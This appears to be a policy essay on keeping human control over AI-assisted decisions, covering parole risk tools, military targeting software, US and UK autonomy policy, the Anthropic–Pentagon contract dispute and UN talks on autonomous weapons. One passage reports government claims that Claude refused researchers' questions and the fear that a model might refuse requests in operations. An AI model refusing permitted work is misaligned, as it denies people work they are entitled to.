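Institutions consist of people too, so a committee could accept a vendor's accuracy figures as readily as a parole officer accepts a score. But a committee has more time, and can call in outside experts for a single decision that affects thousands of cases. It can't notice that one prisoner finished a treatment programme last week, because somebody has to look at the individual file to see that.

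Institutional approval and case-by-case review are therefore compatible. Under Green's first stage, the agency can still use human reviewers, but it must show that they improve decisions before relying on them.

### A test protocol

A ministry that wants to know whether its parole officers can control a risk program could test them as follows:

1. **Collect cases with known answers.** Independent experts establish the facts of each case without seeing the program's output.
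2. **Divide the cases at random.** Officers decide some of them with the program and others without it. The testers also record what the program would have decided alone.
3. **Record a first judgement.** Officers who use the program enter a provisional decision before they see its output.
4. **Plant errors.** The testers alter a known share of the outputs, for example by giving the program another prisoner's convictions.
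5. **Log the review.** The testers record how long each review takes, which documents the officer opens, the final decision and the reasons for it.
6. **Calculate both override rates.** The testers work out separately how often officers reversed wrong outputs and right ones, and compare the total number of errors with and without the program.

The hardest part of testing human review is finding cases where the right answer is known. Reoffending records cover only released prisoners, and two good judges can disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Testers can avoid both problems by planting factual errors. If the program has used the wrong man's convictions, its output is unfounded whatever one thinks about parole. Testers should plant missing warnings as well as false ones, because people can also go wrong by assuming that no warning means no danger.

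The first judgement lets the testers separate the machine's influence from the officer's own opinion.

| First judgement | Program's output | If the officer keeps her judgement | If she changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | She resists a bad output | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | She misses a correction | The program has helped her |
| Right | Right | Both were right, which reveals little about control | She has talked herself out of the right answer |
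| Wrong | Wrong | Neither corrects the other | She has found the error, probably by looking at the file again |

Asking officers for a judgement before they see the output may change how they work. They may read the file more carefully, or be reluctant to change what they wrote. If the office doesn't normally ask for a first judgement, the test should include another group who see the output straight away. Otherwise it may measure a better procedure than the one in use.

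Planted errors should also be rare. Half of the chatbot's answers in the Wharton experiments were wrong, and a reviewer who sees that many errors has good reason to become suspicious. A reviewer in an office where 2% of outputs are wrong may have stopped looking for errors. But planting 50 errors at a rate of 2% takes 2,500 cases, or about two working weeks for ten reviewers who spend twenty minutes on each case. A longer test also has the advantage of including tired reviewers. In an eight-month study of a US technology company, mentioned in The Straits Times, generative AI raised productivity but brought mental fatigue and weaker decisions.

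Nobody should stay in prison because of a planted error, so testers can use closed cases or remove the errors before any decision takes effect. Military tests should take place in a simulator. Officers should know that tests take place but not which cases they include. Afterwards, they should learn which errors they missed, since feedback seems to be one of the few things that might help.

### How much a test can prove

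Suppose officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%. Another 50 errors of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of planted errors. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, this gives a range of roughly 46% to 74%. The officers may be missing a quarter of the errors or more than half.

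This can leave open whether human review improves decisions. If the program errs in 10% of cases, the highest acceptable false-override rate is 5.1% when officers catch 46% of the errors and 8.2% when they catch 74%. An office with a false-override rate of 6% could therefore be above or below the limit.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 46–74% |
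| 200 | 120 | 53–67% |
| 500 | 300 | 56–64% |

Planting four times as many errors halves the width of the range. The formula also assumes that each error is an independent trial. If five officers handle ten errors each and one of them never opens the file, whether a fifth of the errors are caught depends on her habits alone, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Even the result in the opening example is uncertain. The reviewers added 45 errors and repaired 30, a net increase of 15 errors. The margin of error for that difference is about 1.96 × √(45 + 30), or 17. The review might therefore have done no harm, but a ministry couldn't claim from those 1,000 cases that it had helped. If the ministry has to justify using the program, as Green proposes, it needs a larger test before going ahead.

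### Why an override rate proves little

An overall override rate is much easier to obtain than any of this, because an office only needs to compare outputs with final decisions. In the opening example, the reviewers reversed 75 of 1,000 outputs, or 7.5%. Reviewers at a second office with the same system might also reverse 75 outputs, 70 of them wrong and 5 right. That office would end up with 35 errors and the first office with 115, although both have the same override rate.

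A high override rate may mean that reviewers think for themselves, that they distrust the program whatever it recommends, or that the program is so bad that the office should stop using it. A low rate is just as ambiguous, as with RisCanvi's validators.

Some overrides reflect a judge's values rather than an error by the program. A judge may accept the program's risk estimate and still release the prisoner because she gives more weight to his liberty. An auditor should count such cases separately, because treating them as false overrides would penalise the judge for weighing risk against liberty, a part of her job that the program can't do.

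Turning the override rate into a target would make it even less informative. If a ministry required officers to reverse at least 5% of outputs, they could meet the quota by reversing borderline cases that nobody would complain about. A maximum rate would punish officers for refusing to accept outputs. A sudden change in the rate is more useful to an auditor than its level. If overrides fall by half in the month after managers raise the daily caseload, while the software and the kinds of cases stay the same, the auditor has good reason to plant some errors and see which ones the officers still notice.

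## Keeping human control over a military strike

By the time an officer releases a weapon, engineers have built it, lawyers have reviewed it, analysts have picked a target and somebody has estimated how many civilians may die. The officer may still be able to abort the strike after launch, and there may be an investigation if something goes wrong. AI can be used at any of these stages, and people can lose control at each one.

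### Designing and reviewing the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The British NGO Article 36 is named after this provision. Every G7 state except the United States has joined the treaty, but US policy also requires legal reviews of new weapons.

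Engineers choose the images an AI learns from, which affects what it will mistake for a tank. Lawyers then decide whether an army can use the weapon lawfully, and under what conditions. Their review is of little use if the tests they rely on don't resemble the battlefield, or if the software changes afterwards. A targeting program may behave differently after its next update, unlike an artillery shell, which will behave much the same way ten years after its review.

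Haste is another problem. In a memo of September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. He issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be enough to review a gun that fires nets, but for software that has to tell hostile drones from friendly ones, a lot depends on what the lawyers count as required information, because the ten days start only when they have it.

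### Identifying the target

AI can search drone video, satellite images and phone records for objects or people that resemble known targets. An analyst then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The analyst loses control if her check can't reveal the mistakes the software is likely to make.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender, an Israeli system, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war, found that the system was right about 90% of the time, and then allowed officers to rely on its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm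 that it was a man.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts contradict each other on what the software did and how officers used it, and outsiders can't determine which is correct without the system's logs.

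If Abraham's sources are right, the check could catch a phone that a militant had passed on to his wife, but not a civil defence worker whose calls looked like a militant's. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. An error rate of 10% would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not necessarily that there were 3,700 wrongful attacks, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list.

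### Estimating civilian harm and approving the attack

Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the commander has to decide whether the expected harm to them would be excessive. She can't judge that properly if the estimate is wrong and her screen doesn't show how uncertain it is.

Abraham's sources said that if the army believed half the residents of a neighbourhood had fled, the program estimated that a house that normally held ten people now held five. Suppose that five of ten such houses are empty and the other five still hold ten people each. The program would count five people in every house. A commander who would accept at most seven civilian deaths in any one attack would approve all ten attacks, and five of them would exceed her limit. The Israeli army said its procedures required an individual assessment of the expected harm for each target.

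By the time a commander approves an attack, AI may already have ranked the targets and matched each to a weapon. The commander could use the time saved to examine each target more closely or to attack more of them. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the doctrine points towards more attacks. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV, the Pentagon expects in the doctrine that AI will "increase the tempo of operations".

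### Launching and aborting

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also had no link to the wider air picture because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

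Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, writes in his book *Army of None* that an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, without intending to fire yet. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

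A rule that a person must approve each launch might have saved the F/A-18, but it wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot operators who shot it down did approve the launch. The army could have allowed automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for a decision, and required approval for everything else. But the F/A-18 would still have been in danger, because software classified the targets. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 2005 that Patriot operators needed more control, and that with so many aircraft in the sky, even very rare mistakes were likely to kill someone.

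Additional Protocol I requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Nobody can do this after launching a missile that can't change course. An operator can call off a loitering munition, but only while the radio link works. *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this link as a critical weakness of current drones, because most of them fall or drift off course when an enemy jams it. Onboard autonomy lets a drone continue its attack without the link, but the operator then can't abort it.

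### Investigating afterwards: the strikes on Iran

After an attack, software can compare satellite images to estimate the damage, and software logs can show how the target was chosen. People have to establish what went wrong and who is responsible. They may fail if nobody kept the logs, or if they rely on the software that selected the target to confirm that the choice was right.

The US strikes on Iran in 2026 show how little outsiders may know about AI's role in an attack. According to NDTV, a strike hit an elementary school beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. None of this shows that AI selected the school. To find out, investigators would need to know who or what first marked the building, how old the images were, and whether an analyst had looked for signs that it was a school.

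IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that, in the wider campaign, a chatbot made by Anthropic, an American AI company, helped to identify nearly 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Both accounts can be true if the chatbot suggested targets and officers chose among them.

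A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer on each, since many could have worked in parallel and prepared some of the targets before the war. For example, 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts could have spent twenty minutes on each target. Speed alone therefore doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the targets properly. The Pentagon could support its account by releasing the number of reviewers, their review times and how many suggestions they rejected.

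### What a rule about the trigger misses

Suppose a program scans 5,000 buildings and shows a commander the forty it rates most likely to be enemy positions. She examines all forty and approves thirty, which satisfies any rule that a human must approve each target. But the program selected both the forty buildings and the facts she saw about them. If it left out a playground behind one of the buildings, she can't take that into account.

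Commanders have always depended on staff to filter information for them. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a building is on the target list and what he left out, and can discipline him if he concealed something. A program may not have kept a record of what it discarded, and its explanation may not describe how it arrived at the list.

CSIS's researchers want the Pentagon to extend the usual definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that commands many drones from a server, as well as individual drones. They also want the military to experiment with autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from its use in Ukraine.

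Under their definition, an army could no longer avoid the rules by putting the decision in a separate program. The definition would still not cover the commander with forty buildings on her screen, because she intervenes before anyone fires. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also calls for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse categories such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. But even clear weapon categories wouldn't regulate software that only advises.

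To cover decision support, a rule has to regulate the target file as well as the launch. It could require the file to include the original images and their dates, any evidence against choosing the target, and confirmation by a second analyst who hasn't seen the program's conclusion. An inspector could check all three after the attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The central rule of the public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

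This is a rule about design. It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. An officer can exercise judgment by choosing where and for how long a weapon may search for tanks, without approving the attack on each one. A Pentagon official confirmed to Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive does not ban any type of weapon.

The directive sets some fairly specific requirements. Weapons must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or request input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that has lost its radio link can't request input, so it must stop. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the status of the system. Testers must also try the weapon against an enemy who adapts to it.

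Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must agree again, except that the under secretary for acquisition decides instead of the one for research. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings are substantially different. Some weapons are exempt from senior review, and the directive doesn't apply to others at all.

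| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that attacks only the target an operator selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects |
| The same kind of gun, but aimed at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption covers only attacks on objects |
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes | No exemption applies |
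| Mine | No | The directive excludes mines |
| Software that recommends targets to a commander | No | The directive excludes systems that are not weapons |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. Congress has since addressed these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA), titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". Notification gives Congress a chance to object, which matters because everyone else who checks compliance works for the Pentagon. Civilians can't use the directive to sue over an attack that kills their family.

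### What changed in 2026

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Trump did not tell the Pentagon whether to keep or drop the phrase about human judgment. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS, and there was still no public sign of it in early December.

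NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine now includes a new chapter on the future, which predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. According to the doctrine, the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

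These passages describe a possible future and don't authorise any particular weapon. When Bloomberg asked about them, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be true of current practice, but the directive doesn't require it and the official didn't define "critical", so the Pentagon could change the practice without breaking its own rules.

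The Pentagon is also reorganising itself to use more drones. It plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A statute would bind the defence secretary in a way his own department's directive doesn't, but the panel's approval is only an early step towards one.

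### How Britain's policy differs

The British defence ministry published its policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. As in the United States, then, an officer doesn't necessarily have to approve each target.

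Britain goes further in two respects. Its government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, while the US directive sets out how they can be approved. Britain is also required by treaty, under Article 36, to conduct legal reviews, so a defence minister can't simply abolish them.

The British declaration is hard to test, though. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. If "fully autonomous" describes only weapons that set their own goals, the declaration rules out weapons that hardly anyone wants. If the term also covers weapons that select and attack targets without further intervention, the declaration rules out many more, possibly including some of the loitering munitions that other armies are buying.

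### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on 26 February.

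Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement that day. He called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But he considered the best current AI models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on improving reliability. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance, which is illegal. He said it wanted permission to use Anthropic's AI for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

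The two sides therefore differed less about what the Pentagon should do at the time than about who should decide. But requiring only that use be "lawful" was a weak substitute for Anthropic's clause on weapons. Neither US law nor Directive 3000.09 bans fully autonomous weapons, so a later defence secretary could have used Claude in one without breaching an "any lawful use" contract.

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which let him exclude its products from military contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations, and in August a federal court in California struck one down. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out about AI policy.

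On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains why the results differ. The California case depended on a statute about sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the statute in the Washington case refers to "any person". The Washington court also concluded that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy.

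In Washington, the government pointed to an agency where Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had opposed because it would break the company's terms. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused requests during active operations, and the majority found this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent, which nobody had shown. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

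The Washington judges decided only that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier whose restrictions it considers dangerous. Neither case was about whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

### Can a supplier's contract secure human control?

A contract has an advantage over the G7's declarations because a court can enforce it between the parties. A company can also act faster than a parliament and often knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer. But the company usually can't see how an army uses its model on classified networks, so it may never learn of a breach. The civilians the clause would protect aren't parties to the contract and normally can't enforce it.

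The army can also buy from another supplier. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published part of it. The agreement allows all lawful uses and prohibits using the company's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, that clause adds little to the existing rules, and the Pentagon can weaken it further by changing the directive.

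Even Anthropic's stricter clause left out much of the process behind a strike. If its chatbot did help to identify targets in Iran and officers approved them, this was probably not "lethal autonomous warfare". A supplier that wanted officers to check target lists before approving them would need a different clause, such as one requiring access to the original images and a minimum review time.

A clause also needs a remedy, and the supplier's strongest one is to withdraw the model. The government can fairly object that people may die if a unit loses its software in the middle of a battle. Another objection is democratic, since voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but not the chief executive of an AI company. But a company doesn't have to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and it can refuse before any unit depends on the product.

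Trump's memorandum now limits both remedies. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum leaves accountability for AI to the military chain of command rather than to outside regulators.

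Contracts can still help if they don't depend on the supplier switching anything off. The Pentagon could require every company that sells it targeting software to report error rates for each type of terrain, log rejected and omitted targets, and display the source images next to each recommendation. None of this would give the company a say in operations. The military would still need its own rule requiring officers to look at the images before they approve a target.

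## Negotiating international rules on military AI

A supplier's contract binds only one company and one army, so rules that also bind rival armies have to come from states. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

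### The convention and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its specific rules are in separate protocols, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accept it.

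The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Any one of them can therefore block an agreement, as WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. The advantage is that the US, Russia, China, India and Israel all take part, and a rule on autonomous weapons would achieve little if none of them followed it.

The parties set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. From 2024 to 2026 it met for thirty days under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 debate. Its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind, so the experts were to draft the contents of a possible treaty without agreeing that there should be one. They adopted their report by consensus on 4 September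 2026.

Decisions on procedure also require consensus. At the preparatory meeting that followed, Russia accepted the rules of procedure only on the understanding that campaign groups would keep to their specialist subjects and make no accusations against states. Russia said its agreement would otherwise be void, according to another UN transcript.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, describes a weapon system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person set the target parameters beforehand or if an army uses it only against objects.

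Just before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood the final definition. According to a UN transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose for which engineers designed it. A drone with both an approval mode and an automatic mode would therefore count even if the army always used the approval mode. This closes a loophole, because an army could otherwise describe any weapon as semi-autonomous and change a setting during a war.

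The definition apparently excludes attacks on a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen. The example In den Bosch gave was a particular formation that they had identified. The exception could apply if an officer sends a munition against six trucks she has seen at a bridge. The definition does cover a munition sent to find any military truck in a valley, because the munition selects which trucks to attack.

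Agreement on this definition is useful. Britain joined the consensus after declining to adopt a definition of its own in 2023, and the US called the agreed definition flexible and clear. But it covers only weapons, so it excludes software that picks forty buildings out of 5,000 for a commander to approve, even if she knows little about the buildings the software rejected.

### Prohibitions and human control

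The December draft had two tiers. It would prohibit some weapons and uses outright and require states to restrict the others. Statements by France, Norway, Brazil, Ireland and Cuba after the adoption show what the group removed or left for later.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human element | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
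| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Significant changes to the mission by the weapon itself | Only with human intervention | No such requirement |
| Modified weapons | States should review important changes | Left for later |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders should take them into account | Removed |

The second row shows the most serious loss. The draft would have prohibited an army from launching a tank-hunting munition over a town without knowing which vehicles were there, while still allowing the same munition over an empty desert. Brazil said that existing humanitarian law already contains this prohibition, so its removal may not make such attacks lawful. But the removal does make it harder to hold a government to a shared interpretation of the law.

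The draft's other main prohibition covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. Such weapons are already illegal. The elements are not binding, and Türkiye stated before the adoption that the word "must" in the report only reflects duties that each state already has.

In the final phrase in the first row, "human" applies only to "judgment". Three days before the change, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had recommended attaching the word to both "judgment" and "control". Under the final wording, a government could argue that an officer exercised her judgment at launch and that software has controlled the weapon since then by keeping it inside a set area.

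Other statements support a loose reading. Italy said that people can exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye said that the phrase does not require constant direct human control at every phase. France, however, understood the report to confirm that humans exercise control over autonomous systems. None of these readings requires a human in the loop, nor does the similar US rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment".

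The December draft said states should exercise control by limiting the types of targets and the duration, area and number of attacks, and by being able to deactivate the weapon in time. These are the right things to limit, but the draft gave no figures, so an army could have set an area the size of a province. It also relied on each state's "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents, which leaves an army to investigate its own conduct. The adopted report also contains some control measures, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) criticised it for recalling general principles without giving specific guidance to the people who develop and use these weapons.

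Ireland also regretted the loss of the June 2026 draft's passage on the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute.

### Two more years

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but they did not get the consensus they needed.

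Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The expert group will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The CCW's experts could spend two years on a text and still disagree about whether it should be binding, and the states that don't want a treaty have little reason to settle that question early.

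Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She acknowledged to Anews that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, described it as "pushing the can down the road".

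These assessments differ mainly in their point of comparison. Before November, the group's mandate mentioned only elements of an instrument, not producing one, so the conference took a step forward. Compared with the seven-state proposal, the result fell short because the conference avoided the most important decision.

The opponents of immediate negotiations gave different reasons. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It argued that humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. The US argued that governments still needed to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding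 instrument at all.

The American objection is the most reasonable of these, since a treaty that requires a review after every "modification" is useless until somebody defines the word. But states can settle such questions while negotiating, as Norway suggested, by having technical experts meet alongside the diplomats. They did this in the early 2000s when negotiating the CCW's protocol on unexploded munitions.

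### Does the G7 act as one?

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), 163 states voted for it and only the US, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The other G7 members, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, therefore supported the resolution, abstained or did not vote.

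The G7 was more united in 2023. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists no G7 member among the states that voted against the first such resolution or abstained. Worldwide support has hardly changed since then. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed by 166 votes to 3, and its 2025 resolution of the same name passed by 164 to 6.

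The change of government in Washington probably helps explain the change in the US position. The stronger demands of the later text could also explain it, since the 2023 resolution asked mainly for states' views and a report. But in December 2025 the US also voted against a resolution on military AI in general that merely arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and no other G7 member opposed it.

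In the September debate in Geneva, the G7 members took the following positions.

| Member | What it wanted next | Its main argument |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Several more years of expert work, with more sessions each year and subgroups | States need more detail on how existing law applies |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that builds on the report | The CCW should preserve its broad consensus |
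| France | A mandate that could cover negotiations, if others agreed | The report leaves gaps that experts must fill |
| Germany | Deeper work on "a meaningful instrument" | Consensus requires concessions from everyone |
| Italy | An agreed approach to effective international rules | States can refine the definition when they negotiate |
| Japan | More expert work towards rules that command consensus | The major powers must take part |
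| Canada | Did not speak in this debate | None given |

The G7 members have no common position on a treaty. France came closest to the seven states that wanted negotiations, but no G7 member joined their proposal. At Apulia the leaders had agreed only that military AI needs a framework, so all of these positions are compatible with what they signed.

The six that spoke did agree on continuing within the CCW, which gives the US and Russia a veto. Germany or Italy can therefore support strong rules without much consequence, because a text that Washington rejects can't pass. Offering them a treaty in another forum would be a better test of their position.

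### A treaty with two tiers

Supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC (2026) asked states to negotiate one in 2027. Its proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or are designed or used to attack people directly, and allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) also proposes a two-tier protocol and calls for states to finish it within a year.

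The best argument for this design is that it sets different rules for different decisions. A ship's gun could go on shooting down missiles, while a drone that hunts individual soldiers would be illegal. An army wouldn't need to have a person approve every shot, but the commander would still have to limit where and for how long the weapon could operate. A treaty would also give military lawyers in different countries the same text to apply. Austria warned that they will otherwise face a "myriad of national approaches".

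A ban on using autonomous weapons to attack people is hard to draft because a munition that recognises tanks also kills the crews inside, whom it never identified. The ban would allow that attack but forbid one on the same crew after they had climbed out. Anyone who supports the ban on grounds of dignity has to explain why the crew's dignity depends on whether they are inside the tank. A more practical argument for the ban is that sensors can recognise a tank more reliably than they can tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle, or notice that someone is surrendering.

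Checking compliance would also be difficult. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update may make a remotely controlled drone autonomous. Inspectors would need to examine the drone's software, which no army will readily show to a rival. Logs from individual attacks could help after an incident, provided the weapon keeps them and the army hands them over.

### A treaty without consensus

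States that want a treaty have two ways around a veto. The first is Article 8 of the CCW, which Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommends as an option. Any party may propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN secretary-general then asks all the others for their views. If a majority of the 128 parties (at least 65) agree, he must convene a conference open to every state.

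By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots. This is one more than Article 8 requires to convene a conference. But the experts later weakened the draft, and a government that joins a general statement may hesitate to defy the United States or Russia in writing. The majority rule also applies only to convening the conference. Under Article 8, states adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus, so an opponent that attended might still block a new protocol.

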